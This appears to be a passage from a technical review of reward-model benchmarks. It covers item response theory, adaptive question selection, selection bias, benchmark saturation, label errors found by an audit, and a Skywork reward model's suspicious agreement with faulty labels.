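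Selecting questions carefully is more worthwhile when they differ more in how informative they are. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the questions' discriminations by their mean. The ratio was 0.97 for WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, where a few questions were far more informative than the rest. It was 0.46 for SimpleSafety, where a random sample should do nearly as well as a chosen one. A researcher can calculate the same ratio for any table of reward-model answers before building anything more elaborate.

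### What adaptive selection achieved

Fluid Benchmarking, a method from Hofmann and colleagues, chooses questions one at a time. It picks the question that is most informative given its current estimate of the model's ability, then updates the estimate based on whether the model answers correctly. The next question is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

They used the results of 102 language models to fit the question parameters for six benchmarks. They then tested the method on six other models at many points during training, comparing it with accuracy on randomly chosen questions. To check validity, they measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill.

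| Measure | 10 random questions | 10 selected | 500 random questions | 500 selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in predicted rank (lower is better) | 20.0 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between training steps (lower is better) | 29.0 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| Agreement with the order of training (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The gain in stability persists with 500 questions, but the gain in rank prediction almost disappears. Hofmann and colleagues also estimated ability from random questions, to separate the effect of the ability scale from the effect of choosing the questions. The ability scale produced most of the improvement in rank prediction, and choosing the questions produced most of the improvement in stability. With 500 random questions, the ability estimates fluctuated slightly more than plain accuracy did.

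During the last 30% of a training run, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, hardly changed. Its estimated ability kept rising because the selected questions were the few that it could still get wrong. A benchmark can therefore contain a usable subset of questions even when overall accuracy is near the ceiling, and researchers could look for one before discarding a benchmark for reward models. That subset may be too small, however. If a model scores 97% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, only a few dozen may be useful.

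These results come from language models during initial training, and nobody has shown the same gains for reward models. Saving computation also matters less for reward models, since scoring a response takes a single pass. In a bias study, selection is mainly useful for finding questions of suitable difficulty.

The method has two limits that would carry over. If none of the original 102 models solved a question, the fit can't determine how much harder it is than other unsolved ones, so few questions of known difficulty remain for testing a new model that surpasses all of them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, points out that a single ability scale can also miss differences between skills. On RewardBench 2, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 89.8% on mathematics and 80.5% on staying on topic, while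 the best Skywork reward model scores 77.6% and 98.4%. Neither model is better in both areas, so a single difficulty rating for each question can't be right for the two of them. Fitting each domain separately would help, but RewardBench 2 has only 183 mathematics questions to select from.

### Many reward models, fewer independent ones

Difficulty estimates also depend on the models used to produce them, and reward models are often closely related. Seven of the 21 best entries that Malik and colleagues list come from one developer, Skywork. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) examined 174 reward models on RewardBench 2, mainly to test whether combining all their verdicts predicts the right answer better than combining only the best few.

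Li fitted a two-parameter model in which discrimination is a property of the reward model instead of the question, then split the variation in results between the models and the questions' difficulty. Differences between models accounted for 96.4% of it. Adding four more models to the 174 hardly improved the combined prediction, and one way of combining the verdicts made it slightly worse with the extra models. Li concludes that question difficulty is not what limits the information from a further model. On this reading, a new model adds little because the 174 come from a small number of related training recipes, with shared base models and preference data, so its verdicts mostly repeat those of the others.

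The explanation is plausible, but the analysis supports it only weakly. The 96.4% figure shows that the models differ widely in ability, not that they repeat each other. It may also be inflated. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of questions whether they are easy or hard. Its fitted curve is then almost flat, with a discrimination of perhaps 0.1, and can reach 90% only if the model's ability is set to about 22. Li multiplies the variance of the abilities by the average squared discrimination over all the models, so a few models with such extreme abilities can dominate the total.

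The prediction results have a more serious problem. On JudgeBench, another of Li's datasets, the combined verdicts were right 73.9% of the time before calibration, a step that rescales the combined score into a probability. That is about 46 errors on the 175 or so questions in each evaluation half. After calibration, the average logarithmic loss was 0.016. Each wrong prediction adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so at most four predictions could have been wrong. Rescaling one score shouldn't be able to remove 42 errors unless the reference answer always had the same code in the data, because calibration could then learn to predict that code whatever the verdicts were. If so, the loss would be close to zero with any set of reward models, and the fact that adding four more didn't lower it wouldn't be evidence about shared recipes.

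A direct test would compare how often reward models make the same mistakes within a family and across families, after adjusting for their accuracy. Researchers could do this with the released responses to RewardBench 2. Until someone does, it is safer to count families as well as models. If most of the models behind a difficulty estimate were built on Llama, the estimate describes how hard the question is for Llama-based reward models. It may be wrong for one built on Qwen, especially in mathematics.

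### Selecting questions without biasing the result

The most direct way to find questions of medium difficulty for a reward model is to run the model and keep the questions in the desired range. This goes wrong if the same run is also the baseline for measuring bias, because some questions fell in that range by chance and may not do so again.

Suppose a researcher writes five versions of each question, with different wording and different wrong answers, and keeps the questions that the reward model gets right in four of the five versions. If the model's true success rates across all the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, its accuracy on the selected questions will fall from 80% to 71% when they are tested with new versions. If the new versions also contain a hedge or a user's opinion, accuracy will still fall by nine points even if neither affects the model's answers.

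The filter in Fein and colleagues' test of agreement with the user is the extreme case, because accuracy on the remaining questions starts at 100% and can only fall. A test like this needs a control that changes the prompt in some neutral way. The flips in that control show how much of the effect comes from the filter.

The general remedy is to use one set of questions for selection and another for measurement. *Addressing Selection Bias in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2023), a study of student exams, does this by dividing the questions into a pool for the adaptive test and a separate group for checking the results. A researcher studying reward models could use half of MMLU to find the subjects in which a model scores between 70% and 90%, then test both the plain and the altered answers on the remaining questions in those subjects, so that neither the baseline nor the biased condition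 uses data that influenced the choice. Splitting is practical even for small benchmarks. Half of PlausibleQA is 369 questions, and in the earlier illustration a little over 50 were enough to detect a bias of half a standard deviation at 84% accuracy.

Another approach is to select questions using only the answers of other reward models, excluding the model under study. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests its selected questions on held-out models in this way. The separation is weaker if the selection uses a model from the same developer with the same base model and training data, because the answers it gets right by chance will partly overlap with those of the model under study. It is safer to exclude all such related models from the selection.

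Even with a split, a sharp cut-off makes the selection unstable. With 100 questions per subject in the selection half, an observed accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four points, so a subject near 70% or 90% may be included or excluded by chance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, in a similar choice between two nearly tied candidates, intervals meant to cover the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time. Weighting the candidates smoothly instead of picking one kept the coverage stable. For a bias study, the equivalent is to give less weight to subjects near the edge of the range, and to report how the bias gap changes when the limits move by a few points.

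## Which benchmarks still separate reward models, and how they were made hard

A benchmark that the best language models have nearly solved can still be hard for reward models. The best language models now solve 98 to 99% of the competition problems in MATH-500. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) gave nine reward models one right and one wrong solution to problems from the same collection, and the models scored the right one higher in only 63 to 79% of pairs. Some of the difference arises because the reward-model results are older and the study excluded problems that the answering model nearly always solved. But scoring a finished solution in a single pass is also a different task from writing one.

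The same pairs can be easier or harder for a model depending on its prompt and whether it writes out its reasoning before judging. When Frick and colleagues used Claude 3.5 as a judge, it chose the right solution in 86% of the MATH pairs with one prompt template and 63% with another. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to judge pairs in two ways. When it named the better answer immediately, it scored 80.3% on RM-Bench and 65.1% on JudgeBench, both described below. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 88.2% and 72.4%.

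Whether a benchmark is informative also depends on the reward model's training data. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists a reward model built on the small language model Qwen3-0.6B that averages 22.4% on RewardBench 2, where random choice gets 25% in most domains. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of the same size and family on many more preference pairs, and that model scored 61.3%. RewardBench 2 is therefore well suited to studying bias in the second model but useless for the first.

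### GPQA is close to chance for most reward models

Measurements by Frick and colleagues mostly support the earlier guess that Fein and colleagues excluded GPQA because it is too hard. In those measurements, nine reward models preferred the right answer in 53 to 59% of GPQA pairs, and language models acting as judges did so in 53 to 63%. Chance is 50%. In September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues reported in *Diffusion Reward Models* that eight reward models, six of them older, scored 52.7 to 57.5%.

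Most of these scores are probably above chance. The benchmark has about 512 GPQA prompts with five pairs each. Even if the five pairs from one prompt count as a single observation, the standard error is 2.2 points, so 57% is about three standard errors above chance. But by the guessing formula, a model at 57% knows the answer in only 14% of pairs, and about three quarters of its correct choices are lucky guesses. That leaves very few pairs for testing whether a bias overrides knowledge.

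The evidence is weaker for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the strongest model that Fein and colleagues studied. It averages 75.1% over the benchmark's five parts, including GPQA. If it scored 57% on GPQA, it would have to average almost 80% on the other four. That is possible, but it may instead have scored well above chance on GPQA.

### How RewardBench filled up

The first RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response, grouped into chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. By 2025 the top models scored above 95%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a large set of human preference data from NVIDIA, describes the benchmark as no longer relevant for the best reward models.

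They also pointed out shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics pairs, the better solutions put the final result in a LaTeX box, while the worse ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that gives boxed answers higher scores would appear to be good at mathematics. For some of the difficult chat prompts, GPT-4 decided which response was better, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Both shortcuts are a problem for a bias study because a reward model can gain accuracy by favouring an irrelevant feature.

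High scores on RewardBench stopped predicting scores on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared 31 leading open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on seven newer benchmarks. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.0% on RewardBench but 64.2% on JudgeBench, while Skywork's own 1.7-billion-parameter model scores 90.3% on RewardBench and 72.9% on JudgeBench. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the leaderboard contained fewer independent models than it appeared to.

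Later benchmarks made room at the top in different ways.

### RewardBench 2: four answers and new prompts

Malik and colleagues replaced the pairs with sets of four responses, only one of which is correct, lowering the accuracy expected from random guessing from 50% to 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed into chatbots, and the team checked all prompts for overlap with twenty common language-model benchmarks. Most of the responses come from 20 language models.

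Each domain uses a different method to produce right and wrong answers. For Factuality, some responses come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes, and two language models must agree on whether each response is accurate. For Precise Instruction Following, the team added a checkable constraint to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program tests whether a response obeys it. For Math, a majority vote among sampled solutions gave provisional labels, and the team then checked every example by hand. For Focus, a language model rewrote the prompt slightly, so that the response to the altered prompt misses the point of the original. Questions in the Ties domain have several right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"), and part of the score depends on whether right answers lead wrong ones by more than the right answers differ from each other.

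Models that lead on the first RewardBench score about 20 points lower here, partly because they must beat three wrong answers instead of one. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, a reward model that wins 95% of two-way comparisons beats three equally believable wrong answers at once only 88% of the time, and one that wins 90% drops to 78%. For the top models, the extra wrong answers may therefore explain about a third of the 20-point drop, and harder questions and the loss of shortcuts would explain the rest.

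Scores rose quickly even before publication. The paper's introduction describes leading models as below 40% on Precise Instruction Following and below 70% on Math, but its results include a Skywork model with 66.3% and 77.6%. That model averaged 84.1% overall in 2025, and several 2026 papers report lower averages for the models they test. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports 74.4% with a 32-billion-parameter model, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports 75.8% for the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a judge, excluding the Ties domain. Li reports 87% for Qwen3 32B as a judge, but only over the questions its run covered, so the figure isn't comparable with the leaderboard averages.

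### RM-Bench: small errors crossed with style

In older benchmarks, the better response often came from a stronger language model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising that model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) took both responses from GPT-4o in most domains. For chat prompts, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people confirmed the errors. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers and used unit tests or known solutions to find one right and one wrong. The safety pairs compare a suitable refusal with a harmful response, or a useful reply with an unnecessary refusal.

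They then produced every response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons for each of the 1,327 prompts. In the three "easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. In the chat domain, the short answers average 40 tokens (word pieces) and the formatted ones more than 400.

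Very subtle errors make a benchmark hard, but they can also leave a reward model with almost no preference for the right answer, and so nothing for a bias to override. For example, one reward model gave 4.48 to the statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with the wrong term, "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. The extra length clearly raised the score, but the model had barely distinguished the right answer from the wrong one even when they were the same length.

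In 2024 the best model averaged 70.1% on RM-Bench and scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which is below chance. In 2025 NVIDIA's best reward model reached 82.4%, and Skywork's Qwen3-8B model reached 82.6%. In 2026 Wu and colleagues reached 88.2% with the model that writes out its reasoning. But *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a Llama-based model from Skywork's 2025 series at 96.0%, with 93.5% on the hard comparisons, so at least one model has little room left to improve.

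That score warrants some caution. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged some reference answers in preference benchmarks as probably wrong. A closely related Skywork model agreed with 78% of those answers, compared with 38% for its peers. The model may have been trained on these benchmarks or on data derived from them. The agreement is a warning sign but not proof, and Skywork has not released the training data needed to check.

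A preference for long answers lowers a reward model's accuracy on the hard third of the comparisons and raises it on the easy third. The overall average is therefore the wrong measure of ability for a study of length bias, and accuracy on the normal comparisons is a better baseline.

### JudgeBench and PPE Correctness: answers that a program can check

JudgeBench takes questions from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding whose answers can be checked automatically. According to *FastGuide* (2026), both responses in a pair come from the same model, and only one is correct. GPT-4o wrote 350 pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 270. A second language model reviewed the automatic verdicts, and for the knowledge questions the builders dropped pairs where the model and the automatic check disagreed.

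On JudgeBench, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA reached 73.7% in 2025, Skywork's Qwen3-8B model reached 73.4%, and the best result from Wu and colleagues in 2026 was 73.0%. With 350 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the benchmark can't rank the three. It is much better at revealing a bias. In the bell-curve model from earlier, a bias of half a standard deviation would lower accuracy from 73% to about 54.5%, flipping around 65 of the 350 pairs. This advantage shrinks quickly when the pairs are split by subject, because mathematics and coding have only a few dozen pairs each after duplicates are removed and similar filters are applied.

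Frick and colleagues built PPE Correctness, the part of Preference Proxy Evaluations with checkable answers, from five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (following instructions). Four language models each answered up to 500 prompts per benchmark, 32 times per prompt. The team dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were right. This removes easy prompts and those where a right answer is probably a lucky guess. The final set has 2,555 prompts.

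The 32 answers can be scored in several ways. One measure is how often the reward model's favourite among K answers is right, for every K from 1 to 32. Another is how well its scores classify answers as right or wrong. To allow comparison with language-model judges, the team also drew five pairs from each prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer. On these pairs, the best reward model averaged 69% accuracy in 2024, and Skywork's Qwen3-8B model averaged 75.1% a year later.

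The filter uses the success rate of the model that wrote the answers, not the reward model's scores, so it avoids the selection problem described in the previous section.

A different problem with naturally sampled answers is that their length can be correlated with correctness. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, always prefers the longer answer. It scored between 48 and 52% on four of the five parts, so length barely predicts correctness there. On MBPP-Plus it scored 31%, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. Two reward models also fell below chance on MBPP-Plus, at 44 and 49%. The best score was 74%, from an eight-billion-parameter model trained on data meant to counteract biases such as this one, and it beat a 70-billion-parameter model by six points. A low score on MBPP-Plus can therefore reflect length bias rather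 than difficulty. With 32 answers per prompt, a researcher can often avoid this problem by choosing right and wrong answers of similar length.

### Averages that hide full and empty parts

The leading Skywork model scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2, including 98.4% on Focus, 96.7% on Safety and 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following. Focus and Safety contain 945 of the 1,865 questions, and the model gets about 23 of them wrong, which accounts for only 5% of the points it loses from a perfect average. Precise Instruction Following has 160 questions and accounts for 35% of the lost points. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports a similar gap for a baseline that scores 90.2% on Safety and 42.5% on Precise Instruction Following.

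Precise Instruction Following has the most room for improvement, but it is poorly suited to testing how an answer's wording affects its score. If the instruction is to avoid the letter u, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer makes it wrong, so a reward model should score it lower. Factuality and Math have less room for improvement, but adding a hedge or some extra length doesn't change whether their answers are correct.

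On RM-Bench, as on ETHICS, a middling average can hide very high and very low scores on different parts of the benchmark. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 67.3% on RM-Bench for the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Of the four domains, the model scores 91.9% on safety but is close to chance on mathematics (54.7%) and code (53.2%). The paper's own eight-billion-parameter model, which writes out criteria before it decides, ranges from 64.2% on code to 93.9% on safety.

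RewardBench has the opposite problem, because its average is high but models still have room to improve on some parts. The seven-billion-parameter reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward, for example, scores 99.2% on ordinary chat and 69.5% on difficult chat. Scores on a single part can also approach the maximum quickly. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter judge on mathematics alone, and its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics questions rose from 86.6% to 96.4%.

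The audit offers another way to find the parts of a benchmark that no longer separate models. Before fitting its statistical model, it removed questions on which all its language models gave the same answer, and a much smaller number whose most common answer was tied or invalid. It removed 20% of the questions from RewardBench, 12% from RM-Bench (including 34% of the easy safety comparisons), 3% from JudgeBench and under 1% from RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 lost fewer questions partly because each has four options, which makes the weakest models less likely to agree with the rest by luck. These figures are for language models, so a researcher would need to repeat the count with reward models before dropping any questions.

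### What each way of raising difficulty costs a bias study

Using more believable wrong answers is the most controlled way to make a question harder, because the question and the right answer stay the same. PlausibleQA rates how believable each wrong answer is, so a researcher could give a weak reward model less believable ones and a strong model more believable ones, rather than the same three for every model, until both score between 70 and 90%. If the bias gap then changes with difficulty, a change of topic can't be the reason. However, the ratings come from a language model and may not match how hard each answer is for a particular reward model to reject. A very believable wrong answer is also more likely to be an acceptable answer that was mislabeled.

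Adding options makes a correct choice by luck less likely, but it also makes the bias gap harder to interpret. A hedged right answer must outscore all three plain wrong ones. If the researcher lengthens the wrong answers instead, lengthening all three gives the bias three chances to change the result, rather than the one chance it gets if only one is lengthened. The gap therefore depends on the design as well as on the reward model. Comparing the right answer with each wrong one separately avoids this and requires no extra scoring, since the reward model already scores each response individually.

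New prompts reduce the risk that a reward model has already been trained on the benchmark's questions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez mention that the developers of an earlier Skywork reward model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Leaked prompts inflate accuracy, and they may also make a model look less biased than it is, because training on a pair widens its margin and a wider margin is harder for a bias to overturn. However, prompts stay new only until they are released, and they have no established answer key, so their labels depend on language-model judges, votes or expensive manual checks.

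When right and wrong answers come from the same model, a reward model can't tell them apart by recognising their author, and the wrong answers contain mistakes that models really make. The answers can still differ in other ways, such as length, as the long wrong programs in MBPP-Plus show. A bias study needs matched pairs or, better, two versions of the same answer that differ only in the feature being studied.

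Another approach is to keep a saturated benchmark's questions and change the scoring. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for four benchmarks that no longer separate strong language models, including GSM8K and MMLU. For each task, a language-model judge first sorts the stored answers of eight models into rough tiers, then compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament. The judge follows fixed principles and a checklist. Another language model makes the checklist more detailed as the remaining answers get closer in quality.

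The resulting rankings agreed well with those from comparing all 28 possible pairs (rank correlations of 0.83 to 1.00) at about a third of the cost. On GSM8K, the ranking by ordinary accuracy had a correlation of −0.57 with the full comparison, although with only eight models this could be chance. The paper warns that a wider spread of scores doesn't make a ranking valid. In its own results, scoring GSM8K answers with a fixed set of criteria spread the models almost six times as widely as accuracy did, but the ranking had a correlation of only 0.26 with the full comparison.

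SEAL is a poor fit for a study that relates bias to correctness. It compares reward models against a language-model judge, which may prefer long or confident answers, and when all the answers are correct, there is no other way to decide which is better. A reward model that shared the judge's preferences would look accurate. The method could still help find differences in style on a full benchmark, where the question is which kind of correct answer a reward model favours.

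### Where the benchmarks stand

The best scores in the table are lower bounds on what current models can reach. The 2026 comparisons by Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues still use GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, as language-model judges, and newer frontier models would probably score higher. Skywork's eight-billion-parameter Llama models beat its Qwen3-8B model on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, so they probably also score higher on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness than the figures in the table. The room left is the gap between the best score and 100%, but faulty labels make the usable part of that gap smaller. The last column refers to reward models of about eight billion parameters that score in a single pass, as in the study by Fein and colleagues.

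| Benchmark | Chance level | Best score (at least) | Room left (points, at most) | Suitability for bias work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 50% | 95% | 5 | Poor overall; difficult chat still has room for some models |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% (except Ties) | 84% | 16 | Good on Factuality and Math; Focus and Safety are nearly full for strong models |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 96% | 4 | Good for most models if the baseline uses answers in the same style; nearly full for one Skywork model |
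| JudgeBench | 50% | 74% | 26 | Good overall; too few pairs for separate results by subject |
| PPE Correctness | 50% on pairs | 75% | 25 | Good on MATH and MMLU-Pro; MBPP-Plus needs answers of matched length |
| GPQA pairs in PPE | 50% | 63% | 37 | Poor; most reward models are close to chance |

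## When a benchmark looks hard because its labels or prompts are wrong

Wrong labels can make a saturated benchmark look suitably hard. Suppose a reward model's true accuracy on two-way comparisons is 99.9%, as in the top row of the earlier illustration, but the benchmark's builders mistakenly swapped the right and wrong answers in a tenth of the pairs. The model rejects nearly all the wrong answers marked as right, so its measured accuracy is 89.9%. A bias of half a standard deviation lowers this by less than half a point, because the swaps don't narrow the model's margins. A researcher who trusted the labels would wrongly take the small drop to mean that the model is almost unbiased on a moderately hard task.

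Random label errors like these hide a bias, but errors that correlate with the feature under study can also create the appearance of one. If the reference answer is short and useless and the alternative is long and useful, a reward model that picks the better answer looks biased towards length. If the label came from a judge that favours long answers, a reward model with the same bias scores higher because of it. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) separates items with a wrong answer key from items that test an unintended skill, for instance because of a quirk of format, and reward-model benchmarks contain both kinds.

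### How an audit finds wrong labels

For *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the AI company Writer collected answers to 20,986 items from 114 models, six of them reward models. The items come from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench, GPQA Diamond (the GPQA questions that both expert checkers answered correctly), and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH.

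If a label is right, stronger models should match it more often than weaker ones. If it is wrong, they should match it less often. To test this, Land and Bikel add two parameters to the item response model described earlier:

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

As before, $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty and $a$ the discrimination. The lower limit $c$ is the chance that a very weak model matches the reference, and the upper limit $d$ is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model does. A sound question has a $d$ close to 1. If $d$ is 0, the chance of a match falls from $c$ towards zero as ability rises.

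Reading $d$ off a free fit turned out to be unreliable. Most values landed at one end of the range, and the fitting could get stuck, as it did on a mislabelled RewardBench 2 item that came out at 0.73. So Land and Bikel fit every item twice, with $d$ fixed first at 1 and then at 0, and compare how well the two curves predict the recorded answers:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per model. A positive $\Delta\ell$ flags the item.

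Suppose six of ten weak models match the reference and only one of ten strong models does. With $d = 1$ the curve can't fall, so the best fit is flat at 35%, with an average log-likelihood of −0.647. With $d = 0$ it can drop from 60% to 10%, which gives −0.499. The difference is 0.148, similar to many of the errors the paper prints. The abilities come from an earlier fit to the 16,300 items whose results agree with the models' general order, so that wrong labels don't distort the scale.

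Land and Bikel removed uninformative items, and their method flagged 874 of the 19,164 that remained. Of the top 200 flagged items, 95% were mislabelled. That figure leaves out items classed as subjective, where either answer is defensible. If subjective items also count as faults, 81% of all flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

The verdicts behind these percentages came from GPT-5.4, which read arguments from up to three models on each side of an item and decided whether the label was right. Its own answers were also part of the audit. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a preference shared by most strong models. Land and Bikel read every item with a $\Delta\ell$ above 0.05, except those in GPQA, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a label when "subjective" would have been a better verdict.

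The method can mistake a very hard question for a mislabelled one if weak models guess and strong models agree on a plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel suspect this happened with the six GPQA Diamond questions the method flagged, but they lacked the expertise to check the GPQA labels and assumed that all were correct. Even if all six labels are wrong, they are only 4% of the 165 questions, so wrong labels are a poor explanation for reward models scoring below 60% on GPQA pairs.

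### Three sources of error

The most common errors come from mechanical rules for building or checking a benchmark. In one RewardBench question about business etiquette in Japan, the reference answer is a 13-item list that includes the false claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the alternative is shorter and accurate. The label follows GPT-4's ratings, which favoured the longer answer, so a reward model with a length bias would be marked correct on this item.

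Other errors come from the older tests that benchmark builders reuse. In one GSM8K problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The answer is 240, but the key has 150, and the multiple-choice version doesn't offer 240. In a JudgeBench pair about a hawk dropping its prey, both responses are wrong. The original answer was 209.1 metres, but the key changed to 198.7 when MMLU-Pro converted the problem to ten options, and JudgeBench inherited the mistake.

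The remaining items have no single best answer. Some multiple-choice questions list the same answer twice in different formatting. In another item, a carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour and "twice the cost" for each hour after that, which could mean that the price doubles once or every hour.

| Part of a benchmark | Items tested | Flagged | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, multiple choice | 1,296 | 5 | 0.4% |
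| MATH, multiple choice | 4,861 | 21 | 0.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 165 | 6 | 4% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 412 | 41 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 147 | 13 | 9% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 380 | 37 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 112 | 23 | 21% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 97 | 14 | 14% |
| RM-Bench chat, same style | 326 | 44 | 13% |
| RM-Bench chat, hard | 349 | 112 | 32% |

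The multiple-choice sets are much cleaner than the preference benchmarks, which is a reason to use the kind of task Fein and colleagues chose. However, the audit covers only one of their four sets, GSM8K-MC. MMLU, which supplies about half of their questions, has known errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites a detailed error analysis that led to a revised set, MMLU-Redux.

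A wrong reference answer can also distort the hedging experiment, because a reward model that prefers the hedged version of a false answer is behaving correctly. This may partly explain why hedging usually raised the reference answer's score on PlausibleQA questions that the Allen Institute's model got wrong. An audit of PlausibleQA would show how much of the effect is due to wrong reference answers.

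### RM-Bench's short answers and length bias

Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, made the short right answers in its hard comparisons by having GPT-4o condense detailed ones. This cut the average length of right answers in chat from 351 tokens to 40. The human check they describe for chat took place before the answers were condensed.

Some of the summaries no longer answer the question. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer labeled right only restates the task in one sentence, while the answer labeled wrong contains working code. On 15 hard chat comparisons, including a request for an escargot recipe, every language model in the audit preferred the answer labeled wrong. Land and Bikel judged all 15 labels to be incorrect. These items are not among the 112 flagged ones because a filter removes any item on which all the language models agree.

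The audit's counts give a rough estimate of how much apparent bias such labels can create. In chat, a judge with no length bias that rejected every flagged reference and accepted all the others would score about 89% on the easy comparisons and 69% on the hard ones. *Patterning in Practice* follows the usual reading of such a gap, under which this judge would have a 20-point bias towards length or formatting.

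Across all four domains, the same judge would score about 93% on the easy comparisons and 88% on the hard ones. Skywork's Qwen3-8B reward model scores 91.9% and 70.1%. Faulty labels could therefore account for roughly a quarter of its 22-point gap.

Even that share may be too high, because the language models in the audit could have a length bias themselves. Their instructions told them to prioritise level of detail, among other qualities, but also not to let length affect their judgement. The safety comparisons offer some evidence against such a bias. In the hard ones, right answers of about 25 tokens are compared with wrong ones of up to about 440, yet the method flagged only 5% of these comparisons, about the same share as in the easy ones. The models seem to mark answers down more for missing content, as in a one-sentence recipe, than for brevity alone, as in a one-sentence refusal. However,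 right and wrong answers on safety may differ so much that a mild length bias wouldn't show.

For a study of length bias, it is safer to start with a complete short answer and lengthen it than to shorten a long one. If a study uses RM-Bench's chat items, someone needs to check that each short answer still does what the prompt asks.

### The reward model that agrees with wrong labels

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the flagged references on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. High ability can't explain this, because a better judge should agree with wrong labels less often. However, there are fewer independent cases than it seems, because more than two thirds of the flagged preference items come from RM-Bench, where a single bad source pair can appear in up to nine comparisons.

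Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. One is accidental contamination, since the training data come from public preference collections that may overlap with the benchmarks. The other is over-optimisation, in which published benchmarks influence what synthetic data developers generate or which models they select. The answers alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork trained the Llama model and a Qwen3-8B model on the same 26 million pairs, drawn from a pool with more than 40 public sources. The Llama model scores 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and the Qwen model 70.1%. If leaked items were the whole explanation, the two scores should be closer, unless the Llama model memorised many more of those items. The team chose checkpoints during data collection using its own human-labelled data, which is evidence against direct tuning on benchmarks. But it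 also tracked average benchmark scores as the dataset grew, and reported them for an early version of the Llama model. The Qwen model's agreement rates on the same flagged items would be more informative than these details.

Another warning sign is that an experimental version of the Llama model scores 96.0% on RM-Bench, with 97.6% on the easy comparisons, 96.9% on those between answers in the same style and 93.5% on the hard ones. By the rough estimate above, a judge that always chose the better answer would score about 93%, 93% and 88%. These estimates are uncertain by a few points, but a model that had learned the labels, including the wrong ones, would likely score above all three.

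This matters for any study that uses the Llama model as its strongest case. Fein and colleagues include it as the leader of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Their main bias tests are less affected, because the audit found no unusual agreement with wrong labels on factual multiple-choice questions. But they also use RewardBench 2 to check that their bias correction does no harm. If the correction stopped the model from matching faulty labels, the model's score would fall and the correction would look harmful.

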